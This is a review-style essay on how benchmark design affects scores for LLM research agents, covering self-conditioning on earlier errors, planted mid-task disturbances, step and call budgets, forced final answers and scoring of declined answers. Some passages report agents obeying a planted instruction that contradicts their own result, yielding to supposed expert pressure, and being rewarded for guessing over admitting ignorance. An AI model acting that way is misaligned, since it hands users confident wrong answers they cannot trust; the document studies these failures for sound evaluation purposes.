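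Long conversations alone can make a model less accurate. To separate this effect from that of earlier wrong answers, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial chat histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong answers in the history, any loss of accuracy must come from length. As they raised the share of wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They scored each turn only on its update to the total, so the drop isn't just the result of carrying forward an earlier wrong total.

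Larger models did better on long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, and all became less accurate as it contained more. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

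Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes in the conversation. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they worked through each turn independently. Their reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

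Other remedies worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total before adding to it. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but a running sum suits this method unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the student's review, deleting turn 2 would remove Lattice's 81.4%, which the model still needs.

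This is good causal evidence, because the researchers controlled the errors directly, but it comes from a very simple task. For more realistic tasks, they had only annotated records of failed agents, which they checked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks). But an agent might repeat a useless search because its own history misleads it or because it has no better idea, and the record looks the same in both cases.

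A research agent also can't protect itself from earlier mistakes by ignoring its previous answers. EpiBench's rule of checking memory before searching saves steps when the memory is right, but an agent that recorded 83.1% for Mosaic has little reason to open the table again, even if that figure is wrong.

### Why accuracy on correct histories is too optimistic

People who train programs to copy experts met a version of this problem much earlier. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees almost no examples of a car away from the middle of the lane. Once it drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation the recordings hardly cover, so it is more likely to steer badly again.

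Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let *ε* be the program's chance of a mistake per step in the situations that the expert gets into, and let *T* be the number of steps. If the program always stayed in those situations, it would make *Tε* mistakes on average. On its own path, though, a first mistake at step *t* could spoil that step and all the later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives at most

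*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is no more than *T*²*ε*. The number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the length.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that answers five linked questions. Suppose it is 90% accurate when its history is correct and, in the worst case, gets every question wrong after its first mistake. It answers the first question correctly in 90% of episodes, the second in 81%, and the fifth in 59%. Its turn accuracy is the average of the five rates, about 74%. The agent would score 90% on a test that corrects the history before each question, as one version of CypherTurn does.

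Episode success is 59% whether or not errors spread from turn to turn, so that spread can't explain why so few EpiBench episodes succeed, though it can explain low turn accuracy and wrong last answers. Errors can also spread within a turn, where an early mistake, such as opening the wrong paper, may lead to several more before the agent answers.

### When one step is nearly always wrong

If a model's earlier errors cause new ones, one remedy is to hide its previous work. Pushkin and Abbé tried this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when *n* is 13. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position.

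This generally beat asking for the whole solution at once, but it also removed any chance to notice and undo a mistake. With *n* at 12 or more, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Majority voting over many attempts didn't help on those moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Voting worked well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs, where o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

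An average over steps can hide a consistent failure on one kind of step. A model that gets 194 of a puzzle's 195 moves right is 99.5% accurate, but if it always fails on the same move, it never solves the puzzle. A research agent that consistently misreads charts with logarithmic scales would fail every episode that includes one, however well it does on the other questions.

Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead when its first attempts disagreed, and compared predictions that started from nearby positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to *n* = 13, while predicting each move in isolation failed beyond *n* = 11. Some context evidently helps a model catch its own errors.

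A history of correct moves may itself help a model get later moves right. When GPT-5.2 got the first of the eight predicted moves right, it tended to get the rest right. But a correct first move is also more common from easy positions, so this doesn't prove that it caused the later success. Which moves were hard also differed considerably between models, which suggests that a second model could sometimes complete a step that the first always gets wrong.

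### Reading a figure, finding it, and doing both

Testers often measure reading and searching separately, but a model that does well at each may not do well at both together. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a large test of biology research skills, checks this by asking the same question in three ways. In the first version, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives a PDF of the whole paper and has to find the right figure or table. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

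Biology specialists wrote 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables, each meant to be answerable only from the figure or table itself. The model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

In the first version, which gave the models the image, they read figures well and tables even better. Accuracy on both fell in the second version, which gave them the whole paper, and again in the third, which added the difficulty of finding the paper. Web search can't explain the first drop, because the models already had the paper. The drop must come from locating the right figure or table, or from the way the software converts a PDF into something the models can read.

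This is also an intervention, because only the material supplied changes. But the product rule already predicts a drop, because the agent now has to find the figure as well as read it. The agent has trouble combining these skills only if it scores clearly below the product of its success rates for finding and reading figures. Testing this requires knowing how often each agent had the right figure open when it answered.

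Sinha and colleagues give more direct evidence. Their models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them than when they did both turn after turn.

Search tools greatly helped the models in LABBench2 with questions about the text of papers, but helped less with figures the models had to find themselves. Laurent and colleagues take this as a sign that extracting information from a paper remains difficult even when a model can find the paper. A similar pattern appeared with DNA sequences. Models did about as well when a sequence came in a file as when it was in the question, provided they could open the file, but did very poorly when they had to retrieve it from a database.

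Laurent and colleagues also report drops in accuracy of 26% to 46% between LABBench2 and its predecessor. These drops don't isolate the effect of searching, because the predecessor had different and mostly easier questions in multiple-choice form. The models in the study included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones may lose less accuracy between the three versions.

### Planting a mistake in the middle of a task

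*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most extensive experiment on mid-task errors. The researchers turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into chains of 3 to 13 linked questions. They then disturbed each chain, using 13 types of disturbance that might plausibly occur in real work. Eight models worked through the original and disturbed versions from the beginning, three times each.

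A task counted as a success if the final answer was correct and the reasoning behind it was valid. Claude Opus 5 and human annotators had to agree on both points, and neither was told which model had produced the work or whether it had been disturbed. The table gives average success rates (%) for nine of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Example | Original | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation treated as cause | A question assumes that a treatment caused a change | 96.2 | 29.5 |
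| Pressure from authority | Senior experts supposedly prefer a different answer | 89.1 | 35.8 |
| Contradiction of an earlier result | A worksheet doubles a value the agent has worked out | 89.1 | 37.7 |
| Altered data | One row of a table has the wrong label | 93.9 | 49.5 |
| Missing condition | The question leaves out a temperature | 86.8 | 65.4 |
| False premise | A note reverses the meaning of a plus sign | 93.9 | 68.4 |
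| False citation | A summary credits a study with a wrong number | 94.0 | 82.9 |
| Different wording | "Vitamin C" replaces "ascorbic acid" | 88.9 | 83.6 |
| Conflicting sources | A second table disagrees with the first | 93.9 | 88.2 |

The models did well on the original chains, so a series of linked questions is not in itself too hard for recent models. But these chains are easier than EpiBench's in some respects, because the questions lead the agent through a worked solution step by step and the agent doesn't have to search the literature.

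The altered data most resemble the student's misread table. In one example, a genetics table lists six samples from a control group, two of which have a certain kind of mutation. Changing the label on one row leaves only one sample with that mutation. The agent does each calculation correctly for the data it has, but the wrong count leads it to report a difference of 6.1 percentage points between two groups instead of the correct 22.8.

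Success fell by only 6 points when sources openly disagreed, but by 44 points when data was altered. In the published example of a conflict, the agent can see the correct table next to the wrong one. An agent can detect an altered value only if something else in the task contradicts it. This probably matters for literature reviews, because when an agent misreads a number and saves it, there is usually nothing beside it to raise suspicion.

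Some of the largest drops may reflect obedience more than poor reasoning. In one example, the agent is estimating the error in the volume of a cone and correctly calculates that the height contributes 10π/3 cubic centimetres. The next question gives the contribution as 20π/3 and includes an instruction to use that value. The agent follows it, which raises its final answer from 62.8 to 73.3. A careful assistant would point out the contradiction, but it's hard to say how much of the drop from 89% to 38% comes from failing to notice it and how much from following the instruction.

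Lyu and colleagues also found that after the data changed, agents still delivered what the next step needed in 97.3% of turns, compared with 99.5% in the original version, so someone watching the agent would have seen steady progress. In 58% of the failures caused by altered data, the first sign of trouble came at least two turns after the change, when the agent used the affected number.

Once the damage spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, agents seldom repaired it, and in 82.9% of such cases it was still there at the end of the task. For several types of disturbance, late ones did somewhat more harm than early ones, even though more of the task follows an early one. Pointing the agent to an unsuitable method lowered performance by about 31 points when it happened early in the task and 37 points when it happened late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an agent has less opportunity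 to correct a late error.

These disturbances all came from the questions or the data, while Sinha and colleagues made the errors look like the model's own answers. Both experiments show that a planted error can cause later failures, but neither measures how often agents make such errors on their own. Labelled records of ordinary runs are still useful for measuring that.

A high score on undisturbed tasks did not guarantee that a model would do well when the task was disturbed. Of three models, GPT-5.6 scored highest on undisturbed tasks but lowest when the task contained a false premise. Its score fell from 96% to 65%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 95% to 74% and Claude Opus 5 from about 89% to 72%.

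## How does a limit on steps change the scores?

An agent can also get a question wrong because the software stops it too soon. The student's agent needs four steps for turn 4, so with a limit of four, one useless search would leave it no step for the answer. The low score would then reflect the limit more than the agent's ability to read papers.

When a task is a chain of questions, a step limit that few turns exceed can still greatly reduce the success rate on the whole task. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but one turn in ten takes more steps than the limit allows, and the testers count those turns as wrong. In EpiBench episodes with four turns before the last one, the agent gets through all four 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66% of the time and fails the other 34%.

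### Steps, calls, tokens, time and money

Testers can also limit things other than steps. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents separate allowances for web searches and for opening pages, and ended a run when either ran out. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) capped both tool calls and the tokens an agent writes, and counted a run that exceeded either cap as a failure. Its settings ranged from one call and 100 tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work, combined limits of 48 passes through the loop, 15 minutes and about 262,000 output tokens.

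The limit can also be a budget. A prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives the agent $10,000 for 500 questions and sets a price for each search. At $100 a search, the agent can afford one search for every five questions, so it has to decide which questions need one.

A limit on steps favors agents that do more in each step. *W&D* (2026) describes a research agent that makes several tool calls at once. If a question requires opening eight papers, an agent that opens four at a time needs two steps, and an agent that opens one at a time needs eight. With a limit of five steps, only the first can finish, although both would open the same papers. A limit on calls would affect both equally. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts steps and calls separately. Each response uses one step, however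 many calls it contains, while a call budget counts every call.

But a limit on calls ignores how much the agent reads and writes between them. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, allowed twelve search agents 100 calls per question and measured the cost of each run as

cost = *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*,

where *g* is the number of tokens the agent writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The weights roughly follow market prices, so they would be different for an agent that searches its own files. When all the search results were reliable, the average cost per question ranged from 1,100 for AutoRefine, a small search model, to 43,900 for a version of the research model DR-Tulu with its reasoning switched off. AutoRefine cost a fortieth as much and answered more questions correctly (67% against 55%).

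### How two agents can swap places

A *success-by-budget curve* shows the share of tasks an agent completes correctly within each possible limit. Testers can compute one from finished runs. If task *i* took *t<sub>i</sub>* steps, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, then the success rate at a limit of *T* steps is

*S*(*T*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* · [*t<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *T*],

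where *N* is the number of tasks and the bracket equals 1 if the run ended within the limit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten literature reviews. Agent A answers from the first plausible paper it finds, while agent B checks every number against the original source.

| Step limit | Reviews A gets right | Reviews B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 7 |
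| 20 | 5 | 8 |

Testers would report that A is far better if they set the limit at 5 steps, and that B is if they set it at 15. Publishing the scores at only one limit would hide that B is better but slower.

On *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of how agents act on 3D scenes, the ranking of real agents also changes as the limit grows from 10 to 150 steps. Wei and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, two rounds of extra training. Its final score on a set of professional tasks rose from 65.75 to 73.65, but the trained model needed more turns than the original to reach a score of 50. With a low enough limit, the training would seem to have made the model worse.

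Strong recent models can also need many steps. On OfficeTown, GPT-6 Astra took 16 passes through the loop to reach an average score of 40, Claude Opus 5.5 took 18 and Kimi K2.5 took 42. Even Astra, the fastest of the three, finished at 88.4, so stopping it after 16 passes would have cut its score by more than half.

### EpiBench with limits of 5, 10 and 15

Dong and colleagues ran EpiBench with limits of 5, 10 and 15 steps. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased episode success for all the models they tried, but raising it to 15 made little or no difference. Failures from hitting the limit dropped sharply between 5 and 10, then only slightly between 10 and 15.

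Most of the failures at a limit of 10 steps were therefore not caused by a lack of steps. If many agents had been close to an answer, some would have succeeded with five more steps. This agrees with the error labels, in which running out of steps and broken tools together made up only about 3% of errors.

The limit of 15 steps might have helped more if agents could use tools in the last turn, the only turn where more tool use is known to raise success. Extra steps in earlier turns can prevent a wrong final answer only if the agent uses them to collect evidence it would otherwise lack.

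The instructions also encourage agents to stop early. They tell agents to plan their calls efficiently and avoid repeating searches, and they don't mention the limit. An agent that treats the task as finished after six steps will stop there whether the limit is 10 or 15.

It isn't entirely clear what the three numbers count. Dong and colleagues describe their default as ten steps per turn, but in this experiment they call the limit the maximum number of tool calls. For an agent that makes two calls per step, ten steps would allow twenty calls. The numbers probably count steps per turn, since 10 is the default and all other settings stayed the same. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

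The result applies to models from early 2026 and to episodes of about five questions, and other tasks need other limits. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests an agent that looks up answers in a database of linked facts, with limits from 10 to 50 calls. The agent's accuracy rose steeply up to 30 calls and then levelled off. On the larger of two question sets, it ran out of calls on 118 of 258 questions at a limit of 10, but on only 11 at a limit of 30.

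With enough calls available, that agent averaged only about 13 rounds of tool calls per question on the larger set. Setting the limit at 13 would stop the agent on many of the harder questions. The limit has to allow for the longest runs that still end in a correct answer, and the average is a poor guide to their length.

### How many calls before the ranking settles

DeepStress (Rousseau and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the search engine with a model that writes a new document for each query, so the researchers could control whether a document looked trustworthy, addressed the query and was true. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions combine several clues and usually take a long search.

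The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been lower than 100 calls. The ranking by correct answers changed with the limit and became fairly stable only at about 50 calls. Agents that usually make a similar, small number of searches reached their final scores at low limits. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort improved more slowly and kept gaining at higher limits.

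Even 100 calls may have been too few for GPT-5 Mini. With fully reliable documents, it answered 81% of questions correctly at medium effort but only 63% at high effort, where it hit the limit on 32% of questions. It was therefore right on about 93% of the questions it finished at high effort (63 out of every 68). To match its medium-effort score, it would have to get 56% of the unfinished questions right (18 out of every 32). Those are probably the hardest questions, so it might not manage this, but the scores at 100 calls don't show whether the extra effort does any harm.

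A different scoring rule, Rousseau and colleagues' reliability-aware score, gave a stable ranking much sooner, from about 10 calls. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or badly formatted one. An agent that declines to answer or runs out of calls gets 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of trustworthy documents times the share of relevant ones times the share of true ones. If half the documents are false but all are trustworthy and relevant, *ρ* is 0.5 and an agent that runs out of calls gets half a point. If all the documents are false, it gets a full point.

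This rule rewards agents for withholding answers they can't support, so when the documents are bad, stopping an agent early lowers its score only slightly and the choice of limit matters less. Ten calls may be enough to compare how well agents withhold unsupported answers, but not to find out which one answers the most questions.

### Calls allowed and calls used

In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger allowance of calls helps agents even if they leave most of it unused. The agents search the literature and then propose a research hypothesis, which three model judges score from 1 to 10. The researchers ran five models on the same ten papers at each limit: 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 calls.

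Raising the limit from 1 call to 5 helped two of the models, by 0.72 and 0.81 points, and raising it from 5 to 10 helped none. Between 10 and 20, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved by 0.45 points, although it used only 6.4 of its 20 calls on average. MiMo-V2.5 used the most, 7.7 calls, and its score fell by 0.31 points. The share of allowed calls a model used did not predict whether a higher limit would help it.

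A few runs may have needed more than 10 calls, even though the average was 6.4. Chance is another possible explanation, because there were only 10 papers and the researchers made several comparisons for each of five models. The five models' average score barely changed, from 6.56 at 10 calls to 6.60 at 20.

More calls also give an agent more chances to fail. Qwen3.5-397B had no failed runs at limits up to 5, but at a limit of 20 it stopped using the required command format in 24% of its runs. Mo and colleagues left such runs unscored, so this model's average at the higher limits covers only the runs that worked. Counting failed runs as zero would have lowered that average.

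### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent that doesn't know its step limit can't plan around it. It may use its last step on a new search when it should be answering, or give up with most of its steps unused, like the agents that stopped searching too early on SciExplore.

Liu and colleagues therefore built the Budget Tracker, which adds a short note after each tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. At the start, it also provides guidance on how to search when calls are plentiful or scarce. The model needs no extra training.

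They tried it with three models on three sets of difficult search questions, allowing 100 searches and 100 page visits. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Scores typically varied by about a point between runs, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

The tracker was more useful when calls were scarce. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web:

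| Agent | Limit for each tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent did about as well as it did with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at two thirds of the cost. It opened nearly twice as many pages as the agent without the tracker did under the same 10-call limit, but made only slightly more searches. Opening more pages may explain the gain, because a search returns only short snippets and the answer is often further down the page.

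Without the tracker, raising the limit above 100 did not improve accuracy further. The agent stopped because it had concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck, and it had no count of its remaining calls. With the tracker, accuracy kept rising. Some of the benefit may come from the tracker's advice, or from the instruction in each note to make the best use of resources. Testing a version with only the numbers would show how much the count itself contributes.

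Telling a model its limit doesn't help every model. Lamb and colleagues told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every step, and the models still struggled to finish tasks within it. Training that penalized exceeding the budget helped considerably, even with limits the models had not seen in training. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more of their budget a task would take, and found that an agent's strength correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with how well it judged its budget needs.

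### Stopping a run live and cutting it short afterwards

A tester can measure how an agent does with a limit of ten steps in two ways. One is to run the agent again and stop it after ten steps, as Dong and colleagues did. The other is to let it run for up to 100 steps, then count every run that took more than ten as a failure, as in the formula for *S*(*T*). Wei and colleagues drew their curves in this second, retrospective way, which takes much less computation because one set of runs gives the score at every lower limit.

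If the agent doesn't know the limit and gets no last chance to answer, it behaves the same way until the software stops it, so both methods should give the same curve, apart from random variation. A rule like EpiBench's, which makes the agent answer when it runs out of steps, raises the live score whenever that answer is right.

The curves can differ more when the agent knows its limit. The student's agent took four steps on turn 4, so its retrospective score for that turn at a limit of three is zero. If it had known it had only three steps, it could have searched, opened the paper and answered correctly from the text without extracting the table. The retrospective score would then be too low. But knowing the limit could also make the agent rush a question it would otherwise have finished correctly in time, and then the retrospective score would be too high.

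A retrospective curve computed this way can never fall as the limit grows, because a run that ended within ten steps also ended within twenty. A live curve can fall, as it did when Fang and colleagues tested software that chooses each action according to the remaining budget. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, its answers scored 60 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones with a budget of two calls and 300 tokens, but 56 with three calls and 500 tokens. They suggest that a larger budget can lead to redundant searches and a less reliable final answer.

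SceneActBench does something in between, scoring the state of the agent's work at chosen points in a finished run. This gives credit for unfinished work, and the score can fall if the agent later damages what it has made. The method suits 3D tasks because there is a scene to score at every step. It works less well for literature tasks, because an agent that is still reading papers usually hasn't written an answer to score.

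Retrospective scores are useful for checking whether a test's limit was too low for some agents. But a user who plans to give an agent ten calls, and to tell it so, needs scores from agents that had the same limit and were told about it.

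## What should count when an agent runs out of steps and must answer anyway?

With a limit of three steps, the student's agent would stop in turn 4 with the Mosaic results table already in memory, needing only to give the answer. With a limit of one, it would have only a list of search results. If missing answers score zero, both runs get the same mark. If the agent may answer from what it has, it can read the number off the table in the first run but can only guess in the second.

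Testers use both rules, and some also give credit to an agent that declines to answer. The choice of rule can change the same agent's score by several points, and by more on a chain of questions.

### No answer, no marks

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives zero for any table cell still empty at the end of a task. Each of its 100 tasks is a table of 64 cells, with eight companies or similar entities as rows and eight questions, such as a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle, as columns. The agent has 200 tool calls and 30 minutes for the whole table, or about three calls and 28 seconds per cell.

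An agent filling in a table keeps its marks for the cells it has completed. The same rule would be much harsher in EpiBench, where one missing answer would fail the whole episode.

Scoring blanks at zero doesn't discourage guessing, because a wrong number also scores zero. Xie and colleagues give a quarter of a mark for an attempt that is marginally relevant, so an agent with 16 empty cells could gain up to six points by writing something relevant in each. The nine models they tested scored between 16.79% and 33.37%, so six points could change the ranking.

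The averages leave out the 26 of 900 model-task combinations that have no score. If some of those runs crashed before producing a table, then an agent loses marks for leaving a cell empty but not for failing to produce a table at all.

### One last reply without tools

EpiBench is more lenient and gives an agent that has used its ten steps one more response, in which it can summarise its search and answer. Dong and colleagues built their agent on the smolagents library, which has a similar routine. When an agent reaches its step limit, the library calls the model once more with the record of the run and a prompt to answer the original task.

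*Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, August 2026), a study of search agents, gives the exact conditions and wording it uses to force an answer. Its agents must answer after 200 passes through the loop, after writing 30,000 tokens, or when the conversation fills 85% of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The software then switches off the tools, tells the agent that the conversation has been cut short, and asks for a report based on the evidence so far. The report must contain a direct answer in bold and end with a confidence percentage. The prompt includes no invitation to say "I don't know." If this last call also fails, the judge receives an empty answer.

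The 85% rule forces some models to answer much sooner than others. Kimi K2.5 can continue until its conversation reaches about 218,000 tokens, but gpt-oss-120b has to answer at about 111,000.

The form of the final answer may also affect the score. In a separate test on 150 questions, Kook and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to finish with only a name instead of a report, and its average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 44.2%. The test included all answers, not just those forced by the step limit, and some of the drop may be chance. Still, two testers who word the last prompt differently could get different scores even if their agents gathered the same evidence.

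In *DR.CREDIT*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write research reports, rewarding it for each search or page visit that found useful new evidence. In testing, they take away an agent's tools if it reaches 20 turns (passes through the loop, in their usage) or fills its context without producing a valid report. The agent then completes the report from the question and everything it has collected.

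They used this rule to measure how much agents had learned by different points. They set limits from 2 to 14 research turns on 128 questions and scored the reports at each one. After eight turns, their model's reports scored 67.69 out of 100. A comparison model, trained without the rewards for individual turns, peaked at 66.41, after twelve turns. If unfinished runs had scored zero, the experiment would largely have measured how early each agent chose to stop.

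Requiring a final answer when an agent runs out of steps works particularly well for reports, because a report based on half the evidence can still meet half the requirements. An EpiBench answer, however, is either right or wrong, so half the evidence may not help at all.

### How much forced answers add to a score

Let *F* be the share of turns the agent finishes in time, *a* its accuracy on those turns, and *g* the accuracy of its forced answers. Then

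turn accuracy = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *g*.

Suppose an agent finishes 80% of turns within the step limit and gets 90% of those right. It is forced to answer on the other 20%, and 30% of those answers are correct. Its turn accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If unfinished turns score zero, its accuracy is 72%.

Allowing a last reply raises turn accuracy from 72% to 78%, an increase of a twelfth. If turns are independent, the chance of getting all five turns of an episode right rises by half, from about 19% to about 29%. Over ten turns, it more than doubles, from 3.7% to 8.3%.

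Forced answers will usually be less accurate than the others, since agents tend to run out of steps on harder questions and then have to answer with incomplete evidence. But *g* also depends on the step limit, and could be close to *a* if the limit often stops agents just after they have extracted the right table.

On multiple-choice questions, an agent can gain from a last reply without having learned anything. With four options and one correct answer, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If its last reply were a blind guess, the agent in the example would score 77% per turn and 27% over five turns, so guessing would give it nearly all the benefit of the last reply.

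Guessing helps less on EpiBench's multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right one time in fifteen. The same agent would score 73% per turn and 21% over five turns. Some EpiBench questions combine several multiple-choice parts in one answer. With two parts of four options each, a blind guess would be right one time in 225.

Some exams remove the advantage of guessing by deducting 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where *k* is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, a random guesser gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark otherwise, which averages zero. This penalty can't be applied directly to episode success, because an episode is scored only as a success or a failure.

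### What EpiBench leaves out

Dong and colleagues don't report how many answers came from the extra response or how many of those were correct, so readers can't calculate what the turn scores would be without it.

Their error labels don't supply the missing information, because they leave out forced answers that turn out to be right. The labels also record only the earliest mistake, so an agent that opens the wrong paper in turn 2 and runs out of steps in turn 4 counts as a retrieval failure.

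Even a few forced answers could substantially change the success rate. Suppose nine of GPT-5.2's correct answers on the earlier turns of hard episodes, about 3% of those turns, came from the extra response. Scoring them as failures would lower its accuracy on earlier turns from 86% to 83%. If all nine were in different successful episodes, GPT-5.2 would complete 10 hard episodes instead of 19, and its success rate would drop from 29% to 15%. The true effect is probably smaller, but measuring it would require the run logs.

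### Wrong answers that were really unfinished searches

A low step limit can also make it harder to see why an agent fails. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions about old conversations by searching a store of them. Using Qwen3-8B and a memory system called LiCoMemory, they first ran 10,000 attempts under a low step limit, and none made more than two searches. They then raised the limit to six steps, reran the 4,485 attempts that had made exactly two searches, and replaced the old results with the new ones.

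The table gives the results as percentages of all 10,000 attempts. The split of the longer attempts into right and wrong follows from the published totals.

| Outcome | Low step limit | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with at most two searches | 61.52 | 52.80 |
| Wrong, with at most two searches | 38.48 | 9.55 |
| Right, with more than two searches | 0 | 10.43 |
| Wrong, with more than two searches | 0 | 27.22 |
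| All right answers | 61.52 | 63.23 |

Under the higher limit, success rose by only 1.71 points, but wrong answers after at most two searches fell from 38.48% to 9.55%, and attempts with more than two searches rose from 0% to 37.65%. The agent appeared to search briefly and draw the wrong conclusion under the low limit. In most of those cases, it kept searching when the limit was raised, but usually still got the answer wrong.

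Someone using the low-limit column to improve the agent would look at how it reads its evidence, while someone using the six-step column would look at how it searches and when it stops.

The extra room also reduced right answers within two searches by almost nine points, so the agent must have kept searching in many cases where two searches had been enough before. The effect was smaller for larger models. For Qwen3-32B, wrong answers within two searches fell from 20.04% to 6.18%. For Qwen3-235B, right answers within two searches hardly changed, at about 81%.

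Shao and colleagues let agents finish, then count an answer as a failure if it took more than two searches. This is stricter than accepting a last reply at the limit, and it can change which system scores higher. With Qwen3-8B and the largest store of conversations, agents answered correctly more often with LiCoMemory than with a rival system, HippoRAG (63.10% against 58.15%). When only answers within two searches counted, HippoRAG scored higher, at 58.15% to 52.20%. A user who can wait would choose LiCoMemory, but might not if they pay for each search.

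### When fewer blanks mean more wrong answers

In *HYBRIDRESEARCHER* (2026), Yoon, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions that need both a database and a web search. During training, they ended an attempt early with no reward if the model kept repeating searches, called tools that don't exist or failed to give a valid answer. They also trained a version without these rules for comparison.

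On the test questions, the rules cut the share with no valid answer from 10.7% to 0.0%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 27.2%. The test had 120 questions with eight attempts each, and the percentages fit whole numbers of attempts out of 960:

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 246 | 261 |
| Wrong answer | 611 | 699 |
| No valid answer | 103 | 0 |

The model trained with the rules gave 15 more right answers and 88 more wrong ones. It is slightly better if blanks and wrong answers both score zero, but it could be worse for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The rules also changed how the model searched, reducing its average from 76 tool calls per question to 55, so we can't use the 15 extra right answers to measure how accurate forced answers are.

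The reward encourages guessing, because a guess sometimes earns something and an attempt with no answer never does. Zhu and colleagues likewise give no outcome reward in training when there is no report. Such a rule can train an agent not to stop without an answer, but it doesn't reward the agent for admitting that it doesn't know.

### Accuracy and precision when an agent may decline

LitQA2, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about biology papers, let the agent decline. Each question included an option for insufficient information, and the results came as two scores:

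accuracy = right answers / all questions

precision = right answers / questions answered

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its precision is 75%. If it must also answer those 20 questions and gets 6 of them right, its accuracy rises and its precision falls, both to 66%.

Both precision and accuracy are needed. An agent can reach 100% precision by answering one easy question and declining the rest, but an agent scored only on accuracy has no reason ever to decline. Precision matters more if readers will copy the agent's numbers without checking them, while accuracy is more useful if they will check every number and want as many useful suggestions as possible.

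A single score can also give part of a mark for declining. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer earns nothing and declining earns *c*, an agent gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than *c*. DeepStress in effect sets *c* according to the quality of the documents.

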